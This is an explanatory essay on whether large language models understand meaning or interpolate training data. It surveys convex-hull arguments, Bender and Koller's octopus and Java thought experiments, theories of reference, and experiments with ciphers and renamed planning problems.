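# Do large language models understand, or do they interpolate their training data? The evidence from code editing and world-model probes

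## What the question means and what evidence can bear on it

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They write working programs and summarize documents that did not exist when their training ended, and researchers disagree about what the models have learned that lets them do this. Some think the models have learned abstractions, meaning rules or concepts that apply to cases that look different from anything in the training data. Others think the models interpolate, producing each output by blending or recombining cases close to those in the training data.

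Researchers were split before the best-known large language models appeared. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, report a survey of 480 natural-language-processing researchers in which 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The dispute took its present form around GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes two reactions to the same systems. People wonder how the systems could do some things without understanding, and how they could fail at others if they had any. The dispute persists partly because "interpolate" and "understand" each have several meanings, and people often use different ones when they argue.

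### How a language model is built

Before training, software splits text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks, and gives each token a number from a fixed vocabulary. The word "tokenizer" may become "token" and "izer". The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them for later layers to use. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) compares the lists to a jury-room table where a new panel of jurors each morning finds the notes of earlier panels. The numbers computed inside the network for a particular input are called activations. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

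Training adjusts the parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine what each layer computes. For a text with tokens x₁, …, x_T, the aim is to lower the average of

−log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the cost. No file of the training text remains in the finished network; whatever it retains of a document, it retains in parameters that other documents have shaped too. To produce text, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the network again.

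Most companies keep their training data secret, but the Allen Institute for AI has made the data for its Olmo 3 models public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes next-token training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text the models can handle. Later stages use example responses to imitate, pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

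In reinforcement learning, the model writes an attempt, a program scores it, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes scoring by simple rules, with one reward for a correct final answer in a specified place and another for keeping the reasoning inside marked tags. For code, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the check can consist of running the program. Models trained this way generate intermediate steps before they answer, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they have improved most in mathematics, coding and science.

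This last stage makes the word "interpolate" harder to apply. Next-token training rewards a network for matching existing text, whereas reinforcement learning rewards it for being right, using text it generated itself. A sceptic can reply that the problems still come from a training set, and that rewards may only teach the model to choose better among patterns it already had. Even so, predicting the next word of internet text no longer fully describes how recent models are trained.

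### Four claims in "it only interpolates"

The plainest claim is that a model looks up stored text. Researchers call such storage memorization, and *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) gives the usual strict definition: the model outputs training content word for word. Freeborn contrasts a lookup table with a compressed description, and makes the contrast exact with description lengths. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data D, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis H, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in what H leaves open. H captures a real regularity only if

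L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A table of the sums of all pairs of three-digit numbers has 810,000 entries, while the rule for adding can be written in a few lines and also covers four-digit numbers. Language models do store some text. Freeborn judges verbatim copying vanishingly rare relative to their overall behaviour. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, cites work that found memorization more common than researchers had believed, and likely to grow with model size. Both can be true, and together they mean that lookup explains some outputs but is a poor explanation of most.

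A model could also fill in templates. *Beyond the Black Box* describes research on "fuzzy duplicates", sequences in the training data that only partly overlap and that models can piece together. Someone who asks for a program that sorts customers by age may get a stock sorting routine with new variable names. A search for verbatim copies would find nothing, yet the model may understand nothing about sorting. But the difference between a template and a rule is a matter of degree. A template with enough open slots is hard to tell from a rule if the model applies it only where it fits.

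Another claim is that a model fails outside its training distribution, the range of cases from which its training data came. Freeborn describes a demonstration in which Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It worked on even numbers close to those in its training data but gave nonsense for odd ones. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) similarly compares performance on well-known and novel chess positions, and reports persistent weaknesses beyond the training data in the leading models of the time. This claim makes the clearest prediction of all the claims, and results from newer models can overturn it.

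The geometric claim is the most exact and the easiest to refute. Since a network handles inputs as lists of numbers, one can treat each input as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and ask whether a new point lies between the training points. "Between" here means inside their convex hull. A point x is in the hull of x₁, …, x_N if

x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N x_N,

where no λ is negative and the λs add up to 1. The hull of three points in a plane is a triangle. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, adopt this as their definition of interpolation and argue that, above about 100 dimensions, it almost never happens.

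A blog post that reproduces the paper's simulations under the same title, *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), gives a simple illustration. If the training points are the corners of a square that covers the middle third of a larger square in each direction, a new point picked at random in the larger square has a 1 in 9 chance of falling inside the smaller one. With cubes the chance is 1 in 27, and in ten dimensions it is 1 in 59,049, even though there are now 1,024 corner points. According to the post, when points are drawn at random from a bell curve, it takes about 10 training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven for a new point to have an even chance of landing inside their hull.

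Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the training points tends to 1 if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and to 0 if there are fewer. That threshold is about 11 trillion points at d = 100 and about 6 × 10²⁷ at d = 200. The theorem concerns a limit and text does not fill a ball evenly, so these figures only convey the scale. They also tested real images, using an image-recognition network that describes each picture with 512 numbers. They picked some of those numbers at random and checked how many test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, lay inside the hull of a million training images. The share fell from 90% with 10 numbers to 26% with 20 and 1% with 30.

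One can object that they measured in the wrong space. Points along an arc differ only in their position on it, so a new point can lie between two old ones along the arc but off the straight line that joins them in the plane. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the last internal layer of small image classifiers from 128 dimensions to four or eight, which was enough to preserve their accuracy. In that compressed space, most test images lay inside the hull. Closeness to training examples also predicted accuracy better than whether an image lay inside the hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) adds that the test images of one standard collection all lie outside the hull, but not very far outside. These results are about images and may not hold for language. Still, they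 suggest that the hull was a poor measure of what people meant by "close to the training data".

So the refutation, where it succeeds, does not rule out that a model relies on lookup or templates, or that it fails on unfamiliar cases. A program that stores a million sentences and returns the nearest one is a lookup table whether the query falls inside or outside the hull. An unusual surname in a stock sentence may put the sentence outside the hull, even though a template is enough to handle it. A case outside the hull can also belong to the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out that when data vary in many independent ways, even new cases of the familiar kind require extrapolation in the geometric sense. LeCun evidently saw no conflict between the refutation and doubts about language models. In 2022 he and Jacob Browning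 wrote, in an essay that Mitchell and Krakauer quote, that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence.

### What "understanding" can mean

In one sense, to understand a word is to connect it with what it refers to. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle". People know the sensation, but a language model has only processed the word alongside other words. The model lacks grounding, a connection between words and something outside language, such as perception, action or the execution of a program. Researchers disagree about how much grounding reference requires. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having touched it because they belong to a community that uses the name, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the argument that models may inherit reference in the same way.

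Others mean a world model, which is an internal representation of the objects in a situation, their states and the rules for how they change. *Beyond World Models* (2025) collects statements of this view from researchers who reach different conclusions. LeCun suggested in 2022 that world models might be what machine learning lacked compared with animals and people. Andrew Ng wrote in 2023 that language models build good enough world models for him to say that they understand the world to some extent. He had in mind Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of moves in the board game Othello.

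A third sense of understanding is abstraction, which Freeborn illustrates with the orbit of Mars. Tycho Brahe had accurate tables of the planet's past positions and could predict new ones by interpolating. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Freeborn credits Brahe with a little understanding and Kepler with more, so on this account understanding comes in degrees.

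The last sense is practical. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who must decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. A score of 95% on a medical test is not enough, because the model could have reached it through shortcuts. She needs to know whether she can rely on the model to apply its knowledge correctly in this case.

A system can easily understand in one of these senses and not in another. A pocket calculator can add numbers that nobody has entered before, but nobody thinks it knows what apples are. Queloz and Beckmann also argue that a language model can have the abstraction, in the form of a sound procedure, and still get the answer wrong because other mechanisms outweigh that procedure. Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it has experiences at all, is a separate question that tests of maps, board games and code would not settle, whatever their results.

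### What each kind of evidence can show

High scores alone can mislead. BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018, came close to human performance on a test that asks which of two statements fits an argument. As Mitchell and Krakauer recount, researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. They altered the test to remove the clue, and BERT dropped to roughly random guessing. BERT says little about current models, but the original score had given no hint of the shortcut. Researchers have five main kinds of evidence to work with:

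- Performance on new cases can show that a model does more than retrieve stored answers, but not what method it used, and it loses its force under contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data.
- Altered tasks, which change the wording or a rule of a familiar problem, can expose a habit that the original problem rewarded, but a failure does not reveal whether the model lacks the right rule or has it and misapplies it.
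- A probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property such as a board position from a network's activations, can show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it.
- An intervention, a change to the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted, can show that a representation affects the output in the cases tested, but not that the model relies on it everywhere.
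- Tracing outputs to training documents can show that an answer has a close source, but finding none does not prove abstraction, because the model may have pieced the answer together from many partial matches.

Contamination is hard to rule out. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes two checks. If the training data are public, researchers can search them for the test questions. Otherwise, they can hide one answer option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Leading commercial models restored missing options from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, far more often than expected by chance.

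Overlap between test problems and training data can also distort conclusions about training. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's earlier training data contained test problems, and further training with rewards unrelated to correctness then raised its score as much as rewards for correct answers. They therefore removed overlaps between their reinforcement-learning problems and the earlier data, and published both the problems and the data. Because the data are public, outsiders can trace the outputs of Olmo 3 to their sources. But its largest version has 32 billion parameters, and the developers of the strongest commercial models do not publish the data needed to trace their outputs.

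## The case that language models handle form without meaning

Good performance on new problems can count as evidence of understanding only if a system trained on text could in principle learn what the text means. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller of Saarland University argued that it could not in their 2020 paper on natural-language understanding, *Climbing towards NLU*. They were responding to claims that BERT and similar models understood language. Their argument is about what the training data contain, so if it is right, a larger model trained in the same way could not learn meaning either.

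### The octopus and the Java programs

Bender and Koller define form as whatever one can observe of language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth. Meaning connects form to communicative intents, the things that people use language to get across to each other. If E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of intents, then meaning is a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I,

and a pair (e, i) belongs to the set if people can use the expression e to convey the intent i. To understand e is to work out i. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want the host to close a window. The host works this out partly from the conventional meaning of the sentence, which stays the same from one occasion to the next, and partly from what the host knows about the guest and the room. Bender and Koller think that a system trained on form alone can learn neither the conventional meaning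 nor the intent.

Their reasoning goes like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. The training data of a language model contain expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training data, however much text they contain.

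*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the conclusion as a claim that language models lack meaning because of what they are, and that more data would not help. The argument's claim that expressions carry too little information needs the most support, and Bender and Koller defend it with thought experiments.

In Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is extremely intelligent and good at spotting statistical patterns, but it has never seen the islands and knows no English. After listening for a long time, it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts to answer A itself. Small talk goes well. When A describes a newly invented coconut catapult and explains how to make one, the octopus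 sends congratulations, because B used to greet such news that way. It could not build the catapult and would not recognize a coconut. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with anything. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier messages made sense only because A supplied the meaning.

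The octopus story contains a prediction, that a learner of form will eventually meet a message it cannot handle, and a verdict, that it understood nothing even while it was doing well. Later models have done better than the prediction implies on the cases that Bender and Koller chose. They gave GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, a version of the bear message and the unfinished sum "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 failed at both, and they judged the sum to be beyond any pure language model. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text, added two-digit numbers almost without error after seeing some worked examples. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears as well, but this is weaker evidence against the prediction, because their training data contain plenty of such advice and the octopus had overheard only two people chatting. The verdict does not depend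 on whether models still fail on unfamiliar cases, which is a separate dispute.

In the other thought experiment, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code published on GitHub, then asking it to execute a program and give the result. During training, the model never receives compiled programs or inputs paired with outputs, and it never sees code run. Bender and Koller consider the request unfair because the code does not specify how a machine should execute it, and they think it equally unfair to expect a model to learn what English means from English text. The Java case is easier to examine than the octopus because a program's meaning is roughly what it does when it runs, so people can check the model's answer without first agreeing on a theory of minds.

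### What "stochastic parrot" claims

The phrase "stochastic parrots", which made this view famous, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely the forms are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They add that no communicative intent lies behind the text, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. The claim about a model of the world is easier to test than the others, because researchers can look for one inside a network.

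Much of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" (Bender et al., 2021) is about other harms, including the energy and money that training consumes and the use of web text collections so large that nobody has documented their contents. Bender et al. recommend that developers first weigh environmental impact and financial cost, choose and document their data carefully, and pursue research other than making models bigger. These concerns and recommendations could be sound even if language models understood every word, and none of them supports the claim that they do not. The parrot passage is mostly a warning that readers take fluent text to come from someone who means it.

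In a conversation recorded in October 2024 and published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender said that she and her co-authors had felt "on thin ice" with the passage on "stochastic parrots", because in late 2020 most people used language models as components of other systems rather than to generate text. In automatic transcription, for example, the model only ranked candidate sentences by how closely they resembled ordinary text, and the information still came from the speaker. Bender also prefers the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, to the noun, because real parrots presumably have inner lives.

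Eamon Costello, one of the interviewers, objected that the models produce new text. Bender answered that this was what "stochastic" meant. She said the system repeats its training data randomly, following a probability distribution, so the output is not verbatim. Because she does not claim that models look up stored text, an output that appears nowhere in the training data does not refute her claim.

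Another interviewer, Robert Farrow, asked whether people might also be producing one word after another. Bender replied that people always experience form and meaning together, and so find it hard to tell the two apart, whereas a language model's training data are "literally sequences of letters". This explains why readers are easy to fool, but it shows that the model lacks meaning only if one already accepts that a learner cannot recover meaning from the letters. Bender also said that when a model's output is true or useful, "that's by chance". Her claim is understandable for a system that only predicts likely words, but harder to accept for models that developers have trained with rewards for correct answers.

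Bender still says that language models only manipulate form, as she told El País in *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she said that readers imagine a mind behind the text where none exists. Margaret Mitchell, another author of the parrot paper (not the Mitchell of the Mitchell and Krakauer survey), makes a narrower argument in *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026). People associate fluent language with intelligence, but she calls it a logical error to infer from this that a fluent system is intelligent. She is right, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the system has no access to meaning.

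### The debate between Bender and Bubeck

In March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck at the Computer History Museum in California. Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, had led the writing of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), an influential study of GPT-4. According to the museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), they were to discuss whether language models understand or only mimic their training data.

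Bender argued that "it understands" is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, which nobody can check while companies hide the training data. She held that a test using only text as input and output measures only how closely the system models its training data. Bubeck said that whether a system understood depended on who was judging. He pointed to rapid progress in mathematics, from high-school questions to problems that no person could solve alone, but he did not claim that benchmark scores showed understanding. He said people could judge understanding only by interacting with a system and probing how deep it could go. He concluded that the models were both parrot and spark, and that understanding was a continuum along which the balance was shifting.

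Neither of them thought that scores could settle the question. Bubeck would accept a long, searching conversation as evidence, but this is open to Bender's objection that the person in the conversation supplies much of the meaning. Bender's demand for open data is reasonable, and the developers of Olmo 3 have met it, but anything outsiders found in such data probably wouldn't change her mind. Bender and Inie (2026) write in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* that even flawless performance of a task people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. On this view, the octopus would still understand nothing if it had told A exactly how to fight off the bear. The argument therefore depends on its premises, and neither the progress nor the failures of models count as evidence for or against it.

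### What assertions in code can teach

Bender and Koller noticed a gap in their Java example. Programmers write tests, and the tests are part of the code. In the programming language Python, a programmer may write

x = 3; assert x == 3

where the second statement stops the program with an error unless x equals 3. Programmers mostly write assertions that they expect to pass. A learner that has read millions of them has therefore seen many true statements about what expressions are worth, even though it has never run a program. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, call this implicit grounding and ask how far it could take an ideal learner. They see a parallel in ordinary language, where people tend to say what they believe. A sentence such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" works like an assertion that two descriptions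 pick out the same animal.

A proof required something more definite than communicative intents, so they gave every expression e a value, val(e, κ), in a context κ, which is the text around it. The learner may ask an informant, who always tells the truth, questions of the form "Do e and e′ have the same value in context κ?" This gives the learner far more help than a collection of real code would, since it can ask about any pair of expressions. The learner must then give each expression a representation without knowing the context in which the expression will appear. It succeeds if a separate procedure, which sees only two representations and a context, can always tell whether the two expressions have the same value in that context.

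The answer depends on a property that they call strong transparency. A language has it if an expression is worth the same wherever it can occur:

val(e, κ) = val(e, empty context) for every context κ in which e is valid.

In some languages, such as sums of whole numbers, an expression has the same value wherever it appears, so 2+6 is worth 8 in any larger sum. A learner of such a language can simply go through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and ask whether each has the same value as the expression in question. It stops at the first match and uses that string's place in the order as the representation. For both 2+6 and 4+4, the search stops at "8". The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they have the same value, so in these languages form does carry enough information, provided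 it includes assertions.

Variables break transparency, since x can be 2 in one program and 7 in the next. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of small languages to show how a learner can then fail. Every program in them defines a function, leq, that checks whether a number n is less than M, and then prints either the result of leq or the word True. Each program states its own n but not M, which is fixed for each language and is either a whole number or infinity. Suppose the learner has asked about every n up to a trillion, and leq came out as True each time. M could be infinite, or it could be a trillion and one. If the learner stops there, it will represent leq in the same way for both languages, although leq gives different results in them when n is a trillion and one. The learner has to stop asking at some point and settle on a representation, and wherever it stops, the same problem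 will arise for some pair of languages.

The impossibility proof is valid, but it gives Bender and Koller only limited support. A programmer who could run every one of these programs would also fail, because each run shows only whether leq is True for one value of n, just as an assertion does. Only someone who could look up M directly would succeed. The learner fails because it has a finite number of examples and must be right in every case, and people do not understand programming languages to that standard either. Merrill and colleagues conclude only that assertions do not allow a learner to emulate meaning fully. They make no strong claims about natural language, which they expect to be harder. In their setup, an expression's value also depends only on the surrounding text, so "the dog" in a given text would have to refer to the same dog whatever was happening in the room.

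*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested networks of the GPT-2 and RoBERTa type trained only on expressions of propositional logic, a formal language for combining true and false statements. When the language was strongly transparent, the networks could consistently evaluate the expressions and compare their values. Removing transparency while keeping everything else the same substantially reduced performance. Both network designs date from 2019, and later experiments have looked directly for the meaning of programs inside trained networks.

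The proofs and experiments count against the general claim that expressions carry too little information to learn from. They don't settle whether matching values is what Bender and Koller meant by meaning. A learner that groups 2+6 with 4+4 knows that they are equal, but it need not know why someone would want eight of something.

### Meaning as a role among concepts

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the definition. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they defend conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. In their example, knowing what "postage stamp" means is knowing how stamps relate to payment, letters and delivery, and a change in one of these carries over to the others. When credit cards became a new form of payment, everyone knew right away that they could buy stamps with one, without anyone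 revising the meaning of "stamp". They hold that someone who knows the right relations can also work out what the word refers to.

Text is full of relations between words, so a language model could have meaning in this sense without ever encountering a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill do not infer that every fluent model has it. Because conceptual role depends on how a system's internal states relate to each other, they argue that researchers have to examine those states and cannot tell from the training data or the training objective whether a model has meaning. If they are right, Bender and Koller cannot show that a model lacks meaning by pointing to how it was trained.

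The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, which Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, challenges the idea that relations between concepts settle what a word refers to. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets connected "water" with rain, thirst and washing in exactly the same way, yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. A defender of conceptual roles can accept this and treat reference as a further part of meaning, alongside the conceptual role that guides thought and inference. Bender and Koller could then answer that reference, the part they care about, is still missing.

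Defenders of language models have also appealed to Deafblind people, who have rich concepts without sight or hearing. Bender (2026), in slides for a talk, traces the comparison to a 2021 blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and notes that a comment in *Nature* repeated it in February 2026. She objects that he cannot show that language models are like people, with inner lives and relationships, and that the comparison demeans Deafblind people. The comparison is also limited because Deafblind people have touch and smell and grow up among other people. Their case shows that no particular sense is necessary for concepts, but not that a learner can form concepts without any senses.

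### Reference through a speech community

Mandelkern and Linzen keep the ordinary notion of reference and ask what it takes for a word to refer. In their example, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and the same words arrive in a text message from Luke, who is taking a logic class. Luke's message makes a false claim about Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, while the ants' marks are not about anyone.

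In Mandelkern and Linzen's example, Luke knows no more about Peano than the ants do, yet his word refers to Peano. He has read only one sentence about Peano, which was false, and the only person who fits his belief is Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with externalism, the view that the reference of a word depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back, person by person, to Peano himself. Similarly, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech can use both words correctly because they rely on tree experts to distinguish the two.

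If reference requires this little, a language model's inputs are words with a history, not bare form. That history may be enough to fix what the words refer to when a model produces them, even though the model has no access to it. This contradicts the premise that the training data contain only expressions cut off from the world. For a model's words to refer, however, the model would have to belong to the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen say only that the usual reasons for excluding it are weak, and they do not claim to have proved that its words refer.

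One reason to doubt that a model's words refer to anything is that a model has no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that reference cannot require an intention to pick out whatever fits one's beliefs, because Luke would then have referred to Gödel. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, thought a speaker who borrows a name must at least intend to use it for the same thing as the people who passed it on. Luke has this deferential intention, but a language model may not. This is the strongest objection to extending the externalist account to machines. No performance test will settle it, because it depends on how little can count as an intention and whether a trained tendency to use a name as others do is enough.

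Mandelkern and Linzen point out that they and Bender and Koller could both be right. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer to things, while Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and meanings. Bender and Koller's octopus picked up the word "coconut" from people who had held coconuts, so its word might well refer to coconuts even though the octopus wouldn't recognize one if it saw it.

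### Training with feedback

Bender and Koller drew their conclusion about systems trained on form alone. Developers now also train chatbots on people's ratings of responses and the results of running code, so the premise that the training data contain only form is out of date.

Access to evidence beyond form matters more in some cases than in others, and it matters a great deal for code. In their Java example, Bender and Koller withheld the results of running programs from the model. A coding system that runs its own programs and reads the output and error messages gets those results, which are the evidence a human programmer learns from. A sceptic can object that a pass or a fail is a crude signal and that the tests cover few of the things a program might do. This objection concerns how much of this evidence the model receives, whereas the original argument assumed that it received none.

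Human ratings bear on natural language, though less directly. People prefer one answer to another partly because it is closer to what the user wanted, so their ratings carry some information about the link between expressions and intents, which is how Bender and Koller define meaning. That information is limited and mixed with the raters' preference for confidence and good prose, and it doesn't connect the word "coconut" to the actual fruit.

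Bender gives later training little weight. In the El Español interview, she says that companies hired people to write dialogues and possible answers, and offers this as a reason the systems sound human. In slides for an earlier talk, Bender (2024) asks which machines can recognize communicative intent. Her answer is no for ChatGPT and "limited" for a pocket calculator, on the grounds that the calculator can assume the user wants the value of an expression. By that standard, a chatbot that turns a question into a short program, runs it and reports the result should also rate at least "limited".

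## The case that language models interpolate patterns from their training data

Bender and Koller's argument applies however well a model performs, but other sceptics make a claim that experiments can contradict. They hold that a language model reuses and blends patterns from its training data, and succeeds only where it has seen something similar. If so, it should be more accurate when a task or an answer is common in the training data, even if rarer tasks are no harder. Its accuracy should collapse on problems that resemble nothing in the data.

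Both predictions largely held for the models of 2023. Newer models have passed several tests that sceptics had designed to be hard for them, and some of the sceptics have changed their position.

### Chollet on skill and stored programs

François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, separates skill from intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given what its designers built in, how much experience it has and how much generalization the tasks demand. With unlimited practice, a system can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still barely generalize. In his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, he gives the example of landing a rocket on the moon. A neural network might need millions of trial launches to learn the right settings, whereas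 people worked out the physics and needed only one or a few.

In a 2023 post, *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, Chollet explains what he thinks a language model stores. He starts from word2vec, a 2013 system that represented each word as a list of numbers. Its lists supported a kind of arithmetic:

king − man + woman ≈ queen.

Adding the same numbers to other male nouns also gave roughly their female equivalents. Chollet thinks that large language models contain millions of much more complicated transformations of this kind, which he calls vector programs. A prompt works like a database query. If someone asks for a poem to be rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, "rewritten in the style of" selects a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. Since the programs lie in a continuous space, a model can also return something between two of them. It can therefore produce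 things that were not in its training data, though some of them will be false or meaningless.

Chollet calls this database "interpolative" in two senses of the word, that it fills in templates and that it fails outside the training distribution. His claim does not depend on convex hulls. He writes in the textbook that success has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity". For some months after its release, ChatGPT would say that ten kilos of steel weighed the same as one kilo of feathers. It was giving the answer to a trick question, common on the web, that compares one kilo of each.

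The account is weak because its defenders can always say, when a model solves a problem that looks new, that the stored programs must have been close enough. The account can be tested only if researchers decide which problems are unfamiliar before they see the results.

### Ciphers and the frequency of tasks

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used counts of how often tasks appear in web text to study GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They expected a system trained to predict internet text to do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones. They did not claim that models are incapable of the rare tasks.

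The main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How" becomes "Ipx". The same procedure undoes any shift, but people use some shifts far more than others. Members of online forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and a shift of 1 is the natural choice for explaining the idea. In C4, a large collection of web text, these three shifts were the most common.

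McCoy and colleagues encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 possible letter shifts. They told GPT-4 which shift they had used and showed it an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and at least half with a shift of 13. It scored below 3% on all the others, including 2% for a shift of 2. A system applying a general rule for shifting letters should not succeed at 1 and 3 but fail at 2. GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3 than with 13, although 13 is by far the most common shift in C4, and this fits the interpolation account less well. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have had a different mix of documents from C4.

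Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 computed the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula, (9/5)x + 32, with 33% accuracy, but scored 0% on (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use. It sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32% accuracy. When sorting numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversal itself was not the obstacle. Web text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often.

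McCoy and colleagues also predicted that a likely answer would be easier to produce than an unlikely one. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input is the one that maximizes

P(input | output) × P(output).

When a model decodes a cipher, its answer can depend on how well each candidate fits the encoded message and how common each candidate is as text. Only one answer fits the message, so how common it is should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will treat several answers as possible, and will tend to choose the more common text. A test of this used ordinary sentences, versions with unlikely words swapped in, and versions with the words shuffled. When each letter was shifted 13 places in the alphabet, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on the ordinary sentences and 13% on the shuffled ones. When a sentence ended in "a bridge of their owl", it wrote "own"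 instead of "owl". With a shift of 10, it once answered with the start of Hamlet's soliloquy.

In these tests, the models had to answer without writing out any steps. In a follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. Its accuracy still depended heavily on the probability of the answer. On ciphers, it scored 92% for the most likely answers and 47% for the least likely. But the gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. GPT-4 had scored 76% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 3% when using the second letters, while o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%.

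A gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder, for instance by asking the model to sort lists in which every word began with "i" in reverse order. The model also generated far more text for rare ciphers and acronyms than for common ones. Familiarity still helped o1-preview, but it no longer limited what the model could do. The model is now two years old, so its scores are a poor guide to how large these effects are in current models.

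### Planning problems with the names changed

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, makes the same prediction about planning in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), where he describes language models as performing "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns a stored record exactly, a model rebuilds a plausible continuation word by word, so its answers can be new but can also be wrong. He grants that this can look like reasoning, just as a job candidate who has practised on old interview questions can seem to work out the answers.

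His group's test uses Blocks World, a standard problem in which a planner must find a sequence of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another. The group replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words. The problem stays the same, and a conventional planning program solves it as easily as before, but a system that relies on resemblance to familiar text can no longer use the original names as cues.

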